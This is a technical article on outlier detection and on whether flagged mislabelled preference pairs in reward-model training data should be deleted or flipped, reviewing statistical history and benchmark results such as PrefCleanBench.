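A detector usually compares each observation with a summary of the whole dataset, which the outliers themselves affect. One outlier can therefore keep a test from finding another, an effect statisticians call masking. In the copper data, the 28.95 inflates the standard deviation to 5.3, so the 5.28 lies only 0.2 standard deviations above the mean. After the chemist deletes the 28.95, the 5.28 is 3.0 standard deviations above the new mean. The committee's example test also rejected the 5.28 only in a second round.

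Swamping is the opposite problem, in which outliers make good data look bad. Suppose the chemist writes down 100 instead of 10.0 for the last of the four readings. The mean becomes 32.5, and every reading is more than 22 standard deviations from it. A rule that deletes everything beyond the cut-off would delete the whole sample. Anscombe therefore suggested deleting only the worst reading, recalculating the mean and testing again, which solves the problem in this case.

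Deleting the reading furthest from the mean fails if two readings are wrong in the same direction. Suppose the true value is 10.0 and the four readings are 10.2, 9.7, 16.0 and 16.2. The mean is 13.0, and the rule deletes 9.7, which is furthest from it at a distance of 3.3. The new mean is 14.1, so the rule deletes 10.2 next. The two bad readings remain, and they are so close together that neither looks suspicious.

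Anscombe's calculations assume that whatever corrupts one reading does not affect the others. This assumption can easily fail for preference labels, because one annotator may label many pairs and many annotators may share a bias, such as favoring longer answers.

In a complicated design, a single mistake can cause swamping. Anscombe described an experiment with nine plots in a three-by-three grid, where each of three treatments appeared once in every row and column. One plot yielded 13.9 and the others between 4.9 and 6.4. After he fitted effects for rows, columns and treatments, three plots had exactly the same large residual: the one with 13.9 and two ordinary ones with 6.4 and 6.3, so the residuals gave no reason to suspect one more than the others.

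An experimenter could still work out which value was wrong. If it were from either of the ordinary plots, the fitted yield there would be negative, and the effects of row, column and treatment would be large, which is less plausible than small effects. Anscombe suggested that somebody had probably written 13.9 instead of 3.9. Correcting the error requires knowledge about yields and how people miscopy numbers, which the residuals don't provide.

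### How exclusion biases a comparison

Deleting outliers makes the remaining data look more certain than they are. The variance of the copper readings falls from 28.1 to 0.28 when the chemist drops the two largest. The committee considered 28.1 unfair to the method, because such a glaring mistake is rare and easy to spot, but thought 0.28 seriously understated the variation to expect in practice.

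In experiments that compare groups, this false certainty can produce findings that aren't real. André (2022), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, found that psychologists often look for outliers separately within each experimental condition. He showed that this raises false positives to unacceptable levels, and argued that exclusion rules should ignore the conditions being compared. A reply, *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, defended exclusion within conditions for cases where a rule applied across all conditions would make selection bias worse. On this view, a researcher needs to explain how the bad data arose before choosing a rule.

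Even an outlier rule that ignores group membership can bias a comparison between groups. Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, simulated two groups with the same spread whose means differed by 0.8 standard deviations, pooled them, and deleted every value more than two standard deviations from the overall mean. This removed mainly low values from the lower group and high values from the higher group, which drew the two means together. With a sample size of 250, the estimated difference was 18% too small on average, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only 56% of the time.

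Larger samples made the intervals worse, because the intervals narrowed while the bias stayed the same. In another of Karch's simulations, with skewed data, deleting outliers shrank the estimated difference by 11% but raised the share of significant results from 55% to 95%, because it reduced the apparent uncertainty even more than the difference. Karch recommends robust methods instead of automatic deletion.

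The same mechanism could shrink a difference between two groups of annotators in preference data, even if the detector has no information about the groups. André's warning also applies here. A developer who tries several cleaning thresholds and keeps the one with the best benchmark score needs a separate test set to measure how well that threshold works.

### Filtering, correcting and tolerating wrong class labels

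In the 1990s, machine-learning researchers studied how to handle classifier training data with some wrong labels, a problem closer to cleaning preference data. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, adapted the statisticians' approach. They checked each label against held-out predictions, as Cleanlab now does, but used predictions from three different kinds of classifier. A majority filter deletes an example if at least two of the three predictions contradict its label, while a consensus filter deletes it only if all three do.

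One of Brodley and Friedl's five datasets classifies places on the Earth's surface by vegetation, using satellite measurements. They swapped labels between classes that experts tend to confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland. The table gives accuracy with 14.2% of the training labels corrupted, for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example.

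| Filter | Sound examples deleted | Wrong labels kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 76.5% |
| Consensus | 7% | 42% | 82.8% |
| Majority | 20% | 18% | 85.0% |

Without planted errors or filtering, accuracy was 87.3%, so the majority filter recovered most of the loss. It did so even though only 357 of the about 895 examples it removed carried a planted error. Some of the others may have been mislabelled from the start. For these datasets, keeping bad examples did more harm than losing good ones. Brodley and Friedl therefore recommend majority filters when data are plentiful and consensus filters when they are scarce.

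Filtering stopped working when the errors became too common for the filter to learn from the data. In a dataset of credit applications with about 44% of the labels corrupted, a linear classifier scored 70.7% after consensus filtering and 72.6% without filtering.

The most instructive failure occurred in an Australian dataset with no planted errors. Each example is a day, labelled 1 if there was no fire and from 2 to 8 by severity if there was one. The majority filter kept 84% of the days without fire but only 5% of the days with one, about 49 out of 972. A decision tree's accuracy still rose from 62.0% to 70.6%, but about 70% of the days had no fire, so a classifier could reach roughly that score by predicting "no fire" every time.

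Brodley and Friedl suggest that the weather measurements may not be enough to tell the severity levels apart, or that the severity labels were too subjective. Either way, the filter removed nearly all examples of the rarer classes, and the overall score improved. They warn more generally that a correct exception to a rule can look just like a mislabelled example. They also warn that if one process labelled both the training and the test data, a high test score may only show that the classifier has learned that process's systematic errors.

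The filters in that study could only delete examples. Teng (2001), in *A Comparison of Noise Handling Techniques*, compared deletion with correction and with leaving the errors in. She used twelve public datasets and randomly corrupted up to 40% of the entries in both the descriptive features and the class labels. The baseline was a decision-tree program that prunes its trees to avoid fitting noise. For filtering, Teng deleted the examples that the first tree misclassified and trained a second tree on the rest. For correction, which she calls polishing, she repaired those examples instead.

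When the methods differed significantly, correction usually beat filtering, and filtering usually beat the baseline. On a dataset of zoo animals at the highest noise setting, accuracy was 87.1% with correction, 80.3% with filtering and 78.3% for the baseline. Correction recovered information that deletion discarded, though Teng cautions that a wrong repair can introduce new errors.

Polishing is weaker support for flipping preference labels than it seems, because it mostly changes an example's features to fit the label. It predicts each feature from the class and the other features, and accepts a set of changes only if ten classifiers then all predict the recorded class. The closest equivalent for a preference pair would be to rewrite the answers and keep the recorded choice.

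Teng's set-up also puts deletion at a disadvantage. An example with many features has many chances to pick up an error, so at the 10% setting more than half of the examples in most datasets contained at least one. In a dataset on hearing disorders, 96% of the examples did, although only 5.2% of the values were wrong. Deleting every example with an error would have left only 4% of that dataset to train on, and most of the discarded values would have been correct.

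### A preference label has no distance

The copper reading of 28.95 looks suspicious before anyone fits a model because it is far from the other readings. A preference label has only two possible values, and both are common, so a label on its own cannot be an outlier.

Several of the remedies have no intermediate option when labels are binary. Winsorising moves an extreme reading to the nearest acceptable value, but a binary label can only be kept or flipped. Brodley and Friedl proposed correcting a label when all the classifiers agree on a different class, and deleting the example when they disagree about which class it should be. With two classes, classifiers that all reject a label automatically agree on the replacement, so their agreement gives no further reason to correct the label rather than delete the pair.

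Anscombe pointed out that if a chemist takes only two readings and they differ too much, an impartial rule has to reject both, since nothing shows which is better. A developer has the same problem when two annotators choose different answers. If a response pair has only one label, the developer can't even check whether annotators disagree.

The distance therefore has to come from a model or from other people. The nearest counterpart to a residual is 1 − s(D), which measures how strongly a label pushes on its own reward gap. A misplaced decimal point can move a mean by any amount, but this push never exceeds 1. The Bradley–Terry loss thus already limits the influence of a single label, much as Huber's weights do. Protection against one disastrous reading, the main reason for Anscombe's insurance, matters less here than protection against many labels that are wrong in the same way.

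A preference label can only be an outlier in the sense that other annotators or a model would not have given it. Its residual is the same whether the annotator made a mistake or had a different preference.

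## How accurate must a flag be before flipping beats deleting?

A developer who treats every flagged pair the same way will be wrong about some of them, and how many depends on the mix of pairs. Let p be the share of flagged pairs that are mislabelled, c the share that are correctly labelled, and u the share that are no-answer pairs, where neither answer deserves to win, so that p + c + u = 1.

Count a correct label as +1, a wrong label as −1, and any label on a no-answer pair as 0. The average contribution of a flagged pair is then

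keep: c − p

flip: p − c

delete: 0

Flipping beats deleting if p is larger than c, and keeping does if p is smaller. By this measure, deleting always ranks between the other two unless p and c are equal, when all three tie. That makes it a cautious choice for a developer who doesn't know which share is larger. Flipping can beat deleting even when the flag is right less than half the time. Since p + c = 1 − u, p only has to exceed (1 − u)/2, which is 35% when 30% of the flagged pairs have no right answer.

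The table works through 100 flagged pairs with two different mixes.

| Mix | Treatment | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Arbitrary labels | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, c = 0.2, u = 0.3 | Keep | 20 | 50 | 30 | −30 |
| | Flip | 50 | 20 | 30 | +30 |
| | Delete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p = 0.35, c = 0.45, u = 0.2 | Keep | 45 | 35 | 20 | +10 |
| | Flip | 35 | 45 | 20 | −10 |
| | Delete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

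With the 50–20–30 mix, flipping corrects 50 labels and makes 20 correct ones wrong. With the 35–45–20 mix, it corrects 35 and makes 45 wrong. In both mixes, the arbitrary labels stay in the data, but reversed.

### Mixes found in practice

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured such mixes for ordinary class labels. They ran confident learning on ten well-known datasets and showed each flagged example to five crowd workers. An example counted as correct if at least three workers confirmed its original label, and as correctable if at least three chose the label the detector proposed. The remaining examples had no single agreed label.

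The table compares three of their datasets with two groups of flagged preference pairs from Anthropic-HH. The figures for the pairs that no outside reward model supported are based on the estimate that 21 of the 40 sampled pairs were mislabelled.

| Flagged labels | p | c | u | Net from flipping 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, photographs | 26% | 46% | 27% | −20 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 13% | 45% | 42% | −31 |
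| Amazon product reviews | 30% | 27% | 43% | +3 |
| Anthropic-HH, 100 highest influence scores, short-answer reference | 47% | 38% | 15% | +9 |
| Anthropic-HH, no committee support | about 53% | at most 18% | at least 30% | at least +35 |

The usual measure of a detector's accuracy, the share of its flags that are errors, can be misleading here. Northcutt and colleagues counted a flagged label as an error if fewer than three workers confirmed it. On average across the ten datasets, 51% of the flags they checked were errors, and for the film reviews 55% were (725 of 1,310). But a majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173 of those 725 reviews, so flipping all 1,310 labels would have corrected 173 and spoiled 585.

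### What the net count leaves out

The net count treats a correct label and a wrong one as cancelling out. In a reward model they don't quite cancel, because the learned reward gap depends on the ratio between them. If r labels favour one kind of answer and w labels favour the other, the loss is lowest when s(D) = r / (r + w), which gives

D = log(r / w)

Suppose the labels on 1,000 pairs all depend on one feature, such as whether an answer addresses the question. The detector flags 100 of the pairs, with the 50–20–30 mix, and 5% of the other 900 labels are wrong. Labels on no-answer pairs are split evenly between the two sides.

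| Treatment | Right | Wrong | Net | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 890 | 110 | 780 | 2.09 |
| Flip | 920 | 80 | 840 | 2.44 |
| Delete | 855 | 45 | 810 | 2.94 |

Flipping gives the best net count, but deleting gives the widest gap because the flipped labels are less accurate than the unflagged ones. If we count half of the no-answer pairs, 65% of the flipped labels favour the right kind of answer, compared with 95% of the unflagged labels. Flipping would widen the gap more than deleting only if the flipped labels were more accurate than the rest of the data, which is much harder to satisfy than p > c.

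A narrower gap between two responses' scores often leaves their ranking intact. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed labels at random in four preference datasets and found that accuracy held up fairly well until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% reversed, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities drifted towards 0.5. New errors from flipping may therefore barely lower benchmark accuracy while weakening the scores that later training uses.

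No-answer pairs add noise whether or not their labels are flipped, because flipping a random label gives another random label. Thirty random labels cancel out on average, but in a given dataset they typically shift the net count by five or six. The labels may also be worse than random. Yeh and colleagues point out that annotators without a "both are bad" option may choose based on inconsequential details, which a reward model can then learn.

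The comparison changes if the 100 flagged pairs are the only data on a question. Flipping them then produces a gap of log(65/35), or 0.62, in the right direction. Keeping them produces the same gap in the wrong direction, and deleting them leaves the model with only what it learned from other topics. Here p > c is the right test. The case for flipping is therefore strongest when few other pairs address the same question.

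### How deletion can empty a topic

Flagged pairs are unlikely to be spread evenly across a dataset. Suppose one has 9,600 pairs about everyday matters and 400 about emergencies. Annotators usually prefer the more detailed answer, but in an emergency a brief instruction is often better.

| | Everyday | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer won | 8,640 | 100 |
| Brief answer won, by mistake | 700 | 0 |
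| Brief answer won, correctly | 260 | 300 |

A detector that has learned mainly from the everyday pairs flags all 1,260 pairs in which the brief answer won. Of these, 56% are mislabelled, so flipping them all would correct more labels than it would corrupt. But the correct labels it would reverse include 300 about emergencies.

Deletion creates no new errors, but it also distorts the topic. Brief answers originally won three-quarters of the emergency pairs. After deletion, 100 emergency pairs remain, and the detailed answer wins all of them. Even if each remaining label is correct, together they misrepresent what annotators prefer in emergencies. This is selection bias, because a pair's chance of staying in the data depends on which answer won. Deletion also cuts the topic's share of the dataset from 4% to 1.1%.

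Research on class labels gives reasons to expect this pattern. According to *CARE* (2026), classifiers tend to be less confident about correct labels in classes with few training examples, so using one confidence threshold for all classes rejects a disproportionate share of valid rare examples. *Learning from Noisy Labels for Long-tailed Data via Optimal Transport* (2024) describes the same problem with loss values, which overlap between correctly labelled examples of rare classes and mislabelled examples of common ones.

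Difficulty can have this effect even when a topic is common. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) notes that some correctly labelled images are hard to learn and have losses as high as those of mislabelled images early in training. It proposes tracking whether the model's confidence in the recorded label grows faster than its confidence in any other label.

A developer can look for selection bias by comparing the share of pairs flagged in each topic, and should also estimate p, c and u by topic. This check can go wrong. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026), a study of body-pose data for construction robots, a control for noise undermined a simple audit of the rejected examples, but other measurements supported the suspicion that the filter was selectively removing one group of poses.

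### Why the size of the dataset matters

Losing some pairs at random from a large dataset lowers a reward model's accuracy only a little. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate from work on summarisation that doubling the data raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. In their own experiments, accuracy rose by 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling on the dataset that benefited most. Deleting 10% of the pairs undoes about 0.15 of a doubling, so at these rates it would lower accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Deleting 39%, the share of Anthropic-HH examples that Cleanlab flagged, would lower it by 0.8 to 3.4 points. Removing wrong labels could easily make up for the smaller losses.

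These estimates assume random deletion, and even a large dataset can contain small topics. Suppose each unflagged label in a topic has a 75% chance of being right. With 25 unflagged pairs, the chance that most of the labels are wrong is about 0.3%, so the ranking doesn't need the flagged pairs. With five, the chance is 10.4%, and adding four flipped pairs from the 50–20–30 mix lowers it only to 9.1%, because barely two thirds of the flipped labels are right.

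### Estimating the mix from a sample

A developer can estimate p, c and u directly by having people judge a random sample of the flagged pairs. The judges should not see the original label, and they need an option to say that neither answer deserves to win. Without that option, they would have to guess on the no-answer pairs, so in the 50–20–30 mix p would appear to be about 65% and c about 35%. The difference between p and c would still be right on average, but the developer would overestimate how many labels flipping corrects.

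To estimate p within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, the developer needs a sample of

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.10²

This is largest at p = 0.5, where it rounds to 96 pairs. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) recommend exact intervals instead of this approximation, which raises the number to a little over 100. The size of the flagged set hardly affects this number once the set reaches a few thousand pairs.

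The sample has to be random, because checking only the most suspicious pairs would overstate p for the rest. For this reason, Klie and colleagues warn against choosing a sample with automatic error detection. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so the developer learns less from ten pairs in one long conversation than from ten pairs in different conversations.

Knowing p within ten points may not settle the choice, because flipping depends on p − c. The margin of error for that difference is

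1.96 × √[(p + c − (p − c)²) / n]

With 96 pairs from the 50–20–30 mix, the estimated difference would be about 30 points, give or take 16, which clearly favours flipping over keeping. In the 35–45–20 mix, the difference is −10 points and the margin is 18, so the sample could easily favour the wrong option. Showing that c is larger would take about 300 pairs. The sample of 100 suspicious pairs that Min and colleagues checked is also inconclusive, with a difference of 9 points and a margin of 18.

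A developer who only needs to decide between flipping and deleting can often stop checking earlier. Klie and colleagues adapted acceptance sampling from manufacturing, where an inspector accepts or rejects a batch without estimating its exact error rate. In the sequential version, the inspector checks one item at a time and stops once the result is clear enough. On a dataset with errors in 6.4% of its sentences, this took about 92 checks on average under strict settings, while a confidence interval required at least 803. The same approach could test whether most of the flagged pairs with a definite answer are mislabelled.

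People who recheck labels can also be wrong, or can want something different. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that an expert's disagreement doesn't prove that an annotator made a mistake. They calculate that, on three datasets where many preferences are close, an expert would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels to judge one annotator's diligence. They propose instead showing annotators some pairs twice and measuring how often their answers match. This comes closer to the definition of a mislabel as a label the annotator would withdraw, although annotators may also change their answers because the choice is close.

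### Rechecking every flagged pair

If people recheck every flagged pair and their verdicts are perfect, the developer can flip the mislabelled pairs, keep the correct ones and delete the rest, for a net of p + c. This beats the better of flipping everything and keeping everything by twice the smaller of p and c, so for a given p + c the gain is largest when the two are equal. The gain is 40 labels per 100 flags in the 50–20–30 mix and 70 in the 35–45–20 mix.

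Collecting three judgements on each of 100 sampled pairs takes 300 judgements, while doing the same for 40,000 flagged pairs takes 120,000. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2022) used a simulation to test which images to relabel first when annotation effort is limited. The simulation drew new labels for each image until one had a majority, so ambiguous images needed more labels. The proposed ranking puts labels that look clearly wrong first and ambiguous images later. It corrected up to four times as many labels as random selection for the same effort. On chest X-rays, even the most basic model reached 90% correct labels with a third of the annotations that random selection needed.

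*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that asking the same annotator again about selected suspect labels can bring benefits similar to hiring several experts. Its calculation assumes that errors are rare and independent, but an annotator who misunderstands the instructions would probably repeat the mistake.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) combined flipping preference pairs with human checks. GPT-4o labelled the data, and a reward model trained on those labels ranked the pairs by reward gap. The method automatically flipped the pairs with the most negative gaps and sent the next most doubtful ones to people. On Anthropic-HH, human labels for 6% of the data raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. In a separate test without human labels, five rounds of retraining raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%. Most of the flawed labels came from an AI model, so the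 method may save less human labelling when the original labels are human.

How well people recheck the pairs also matters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for people to curate preference pairs, starting from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points. When they also had guidance on what to look for in each pair, the gain was 1.1 points. When they could also use search engines and other tools to check facts and code, the gain was 3.2 points.

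## Which has worked better in experiments, deleting or flipping?

Deleting flagged pairs has usually worked better than flipping them. Most of the evidence comes from PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li's benchmark for comparing cleaning methods. Flipping has brought large gains over uncleaned data in other experiments, but such gains don't show that deletion would have done worse, and few researchers have tried both on the same flagged pairs.

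### The PrefCleanBench results

Yeh and Li cleaned four public datasets: Anthropic-HH (160,800 training pairs), PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996), UltraFeedback (54,825) and HelpSteer2 (8,677). They trained the language model Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset, first to imitate the chosen answers and then on the pairs with DPO. They trained another copy the same way on the original data and compared the two copies' answers to test prompts.

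They measured average reward and win-tie rate. The average reward is the mean score that the answers get from a reward model that wasn't used in the cleaning. The win-tie rate is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rates the answer from the model trained on cleaned data at least as high as the other model's. Ties count in favour of cleaning, so a rate above 50% doesn't prove an improvement. For example, if a quarter of the prompts end in a tie and the two models split the rest evenly, the rate is 62.5%.

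Ten of the 13 methods come from pairing each of five detectors with deletion and with flipping. One detector uses GPT-4o's ratings, one uses the reward gap, and two use votes by six public reward models. The fifth uses a difficulty score, which compares how well a language model predicts an answer with and without the prompt. For each detector, the table gives the average reward after deletion and then after flipping.

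| Pairs flagged (deleted / flipped) | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no cleaning) | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o rates the rejected answer higher | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Lowest reward gaps | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| All six reward models oppose the label | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
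| At least four of the six oppose it | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
| Lowest difficulty gaps | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

Deletion gave a higher reward than flipping in 16 of the 20 comparisons. It also beat leaving the data uncleaned in 13, while flipping did so in only three, once by just 0.005 points. Deletion had the higher win-tie rate in 14 comparisons and flipping in five, and the two were equal in one.

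The difficulty gap is an unfair test of flipping. It flags pairs in which the prompt makes the chosen answer unusually easy to predict compared with the rejected one, which doesn't indicate that the label is wrong. Without this detector, deletion still does better than flipping in 13 of 16 comparisons.

### The exceptions

Two of flipping's four wins are on UltraFeedback, where no treatment in the table changed the reward by more than 0.22 points from its value without cleaning. These two wins are therefore weak evidence for flipping.

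Flipping's other two wins came with the unanimous vote, which flags pairs that all six reward models opposed. On HelpSteer2, flipping only did less harm than deleting, since both left the model more than a point below the one trained on uncleaned data. Flipping had its clearest success in the benchmark on Anthropic-HH, where flipping the flagged pairs gave 6.84, compared with 6.28 for deleting them and 6.00 for no cleaning.

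The results on PKU-SafeRLHF are the most extreme and the hardest to explain. Deleting the pairs that a majority of the six models opposed raised the reward from 6.32 to 8.48, and flipping them lowered it to 3.18. But deleting only the pairs that all six opposed also lowered it, to 3.27. Those pairs are a subset of the ones the majority vote deletes, so it is hard to see how deleting them alone could halve the reward when deleting the larger set raises it by a third.

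Yeh and Li do not discuss this reversal. Two other reward models also gave low scores to the models trained after unanimous deletion, so the low scores are not due to a quirk of one reward model. Something may have gone wrong in training or in generating the answers. Three of the four vote-based models on this dataset scored between 3.18 and 3.27, and whatever lowered the score after unanimous deletion may also have affected the two flipped models. The 5.3-point gap between deleting and flipping is therefore a poor estimate of how much harm flipping does.

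### Does deleting beat doing nothing?

Whether deleting or flipping works better depends on the detector, and somewhat on the judge. Yeh and Li had two more reward models, QRM and OffsetBias, score all the answers. The table shows how many times out of 20 each comparison favoured cleaning.

| Comparison | Main reward model | QRM | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion beats flipping | 16 | 15 | 15 |
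| Deletion beats no cleaning | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Flipping beats no cleaning | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Deletion beat flipping by a wide margin under all three judges. Their results were less consistent on whether deletion improved on the original data, and most of the reliable gains came from majority vote. Deleting the pairs it flagged beat no cleaning in 11 of 12 tests (four datasets, each scored by three judges). Deleting the pairs flagged by the other four detectors did so in 23 of 48 tests, about the rate expected by chance.

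Majority-vote deletion also usually raised the average reward when Yeh and Li changed the training method or the base model. It did so in 26 of 28 tests with seven alternatives to DPO, and in 11 of 16 tests with four other base models. All eight of the base-model tests on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF showed a gain, but only three of the eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 did. Yeh and Li did not repeat the flipping variants in these experiments, so their comparison of deletion and flipping is based on one language model and one training method.

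Two of the deletion-only methods don't use the label. Both assign tags to each prompt, such as its topic. One keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags, and the other keeps 6,000 that cover many different tags. On Anthropic-HH this discards more than 96% of the pairs. Both methods still did better than no cleaning on three of the four datasets, all except UltraFeedback, according to all three judges.

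In this setup, a model can improve even when it loses most of its training pairs. This favours deletion, because losing data is its main drawback. But some of the benefit may have nothing to do with wrong labels, since deleting pairs also shortens training and can raise the average quality of the prompts. The benchmark doesn't include a run that deleted the same number of pairs at random, which would help to separate these effects.

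Deletion can also lower performance. The third delete-only method removes pairs whose chosen answer has an extreme difficulty score. On Anthropic-HH, it cut the average reward from 6.00 to 3.97, below every flipping result on that dataset.

### How much to delete

Two detectors rank the pairs and leave the cut-off to the developer. Yeh and Li tried deleting 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of each dataset. These are the average rewards when they deleted the pairs with the lowest reward gaps:

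| Share deleted | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| 10% | 6.14 | 3.99 | 6.00 | 5.66 |
| 20% | 5.93 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| 30% | 6.33 | 3.84 | 5.88 | 6.40 |
| 40% | 6.06 | 3.73 | 5.87 | 6.54 |

Yeh and Li conclude that the best share lies between 20% and 30%. The win-tie rates fit this fairly well, since the highest rate falls at 20% or 30% in five of the eight combinations of detector and dataset. The rewards fit less well, since the highest reward falls at 20% or 30% in only three combinations and at 10% in four. On UltraFeedback, each additional 10% that the reward-gap method deleted made the model worse.

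The results also vary in ways that label quality would not predict. On HelpSteer2, deleting the worst 10% of examples lowered the score by 0.85 points, and deleting the next 10% raised it by at least as much. Differences of this size can evidently arise between two training runs on similar data.

Flipping a fixed share of examples is also riskier than deleting the same share. Wang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the reward gaps on Anthropic-HH were negative. A developer who flips the 40% of examples with the lowest gaps would therefore reverse many labels whose positive gaps suggest they were correct.

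### Why flipping did worse

To explain the results, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had not. The unflagged pairs usually had a clear instruction or a specific question. Many flagged pairs had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for a list of product descriptions with no information about the products. Language models usually give generic or invented responses to such prompts, and flipping the label doesn't improve the responses. Some flagged labels were correct, so flipping made them wrong.

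Yeh and Li give no counts for these categories, and they read flagged pairs from only one detector and one dataset. Still, their account fits a pattern in the rewards. Deletion came first in 12 of the 20 comparisons, and in 11 of those 12, no cleaning came second and flipping last. The count of right minus wrong labels from the previous section can't produce that order, because it always places deletion between the other two.

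We can apply the formula for the learned gap to the previous section's example of 1,000 pairs, 100 of them flagged, but with the 35–45–20 mix for the flagged pairs.

| Treatment | Right | Wrong | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 855 | 45 | 2.94 |
| Keep | 910 | 90 | 2.31 |
| Flip | 900 | 100 | 2.20 |

Deletion works better than flipping because the flagged labels are much less reliable than the rest but still right slightly more often than wrong. Deleting them raises the average accuracy of the remaining labels, whereas flipping them makes slightly more than half of them wrong. A detector can therefore be accurate enough to justify deletion but not flipping.

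The training procedure in PrefCleanBench gives deletion a further advantage. Before DPO, each language model learns to imitate the chosen answers. If a pair contains two bad answers, flipping only changes which of them the model imitates, while deletion removes both. A reward model trained on pairs learns only from the comparison. Yeh and Li trained language models throughout, so their results may overstate deletion's lead for a developer who is cleaning data for a reward model.

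Yeh and Li's explanation for the success of the majority vote is less convincing. They read 50 Anthropic-HH pairs that only GPT-4o had flagged and 50 that only the vote had flagged, and found that the two methods mostly disagreed when the answers were of similar quality. They argue that when both answers are harmful, GPT-4o has to pick one and so keeps the pair about half the time, while the six reward models split their votes and are more likely to remove it.

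But a split vote doesn't remove a pair, since removal takes at least four of the six votes. If each model chose at random, a pair would be removed only 34% of the time. The vote would remove more of these pairs than GPT-4o only if the reward models tended to disagree with the recorded labels. That may be true, but Yeh and Li don't show it.

### How much weight can the benchmark bear?

Yeh and Li report no error bars and, as far as their tables show, only one training run for each result. An earlier study from the same group gives a rough idea of how much the scores can vary. In it, Yeh and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B with DPO on the uncleaned Anthropic-HH data and scored it with the same reward model, but they got 5.30, compared with 6.00 in PrefCleanBench. The two studies used different batch sizes for DPO, and other details may have differed too.

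Half of the gaps between deleting and flipping in PrefCleanBench are smaller than 0.36 points, so many of the individual wins could be chance. Seven gaps exceed the 0.70 points that separate the two baselines, and deletion leads in all seven. Deletion also leads in all nine comparisons where the win-tie rates differ by ten points or more. With 200 prompts, chance alone can move a rate by about seven points in either direction.

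Another weakness is that Yeh and Li chose the cut-offs for the reward gap and the difficulty gap after seeing the results, and they don't seem to have used a single criterion. For reward-gap deletion, they report the 20% cut-off on both UltraFeedback, where it had the best win-tie rate but not the best reward, and PKU-SafeRLHF, where the reverse was true. Choosing cut-offs after the fact inflates both detectors' scores relative to no cleaning. But it can't explain deletion's lead over flipping, because deletion also did better in 10 of 12 comparisons with the three detectors that have no adjustable cut-off.

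The judges are also models, and they may favor the same kinds of responses as the models that did the cleaning. GPT-4o was both a detector and the judge of the win-tie rate, with the same instructions in both roles. The six voting reward models included a larger version of QRM, one of the two additional judges. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's judgments with human ones on 50 prompts and describe the agreement as high, but they don't give the figure, and the check covered only majority-vote deletion on Anthropic-HH.

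If the judge shared the detector's preferences, cleaning would look better than it is, and flipping should gain more from this than deletion. Flipping trains the language model to prefer the detector's choice in every flagged pair, while deletion only removes those pairs from training.

There is a hint of this bias in the GPT-4o results. When GPT-4o did the cleaning, deletion did better on all four datasets as judged by the separate reward model, but flipping did better on two of them as judged by GPT-4o. Deletion still leads overall, probably despite a bias against it.

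### Deletion with other detectors

Two other lines of work have tested deletion with more elaborate detectors. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (July 2025) used influence scores to clean human comparisons of summaries. Removing the 10% of training examples with the most harmful scores raised the accuracy of a retrained reward model by 1.5%. The gain is small, but removing a random 10% should slightly lower accuracy, so the removed examples did include harmful ones.

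Fujisawa and colleagues derived mislabel scores from Hölder-DPO, a training loss designed to resist wrong labels. They used these scores to remove suspected mislabels from Anthropic-HH, and the cleaned data improved models trained with several alignment methods. Unlike influence scores, their detector needs no trusted reference set. Both results support deleting harmful pairs over keeping them, but neither shows how flipping the same pairs would have compared.

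### Experiments in which flipping helped

Wang and colleagues made an early case for flipping in 2024. They found that training a reward model on the 20% of Anthropic-HH pairs with the lowest average reward gaps hurt its performance on validation data. When they reversed the labels on those pairs, the model could learn useful preferences from them.

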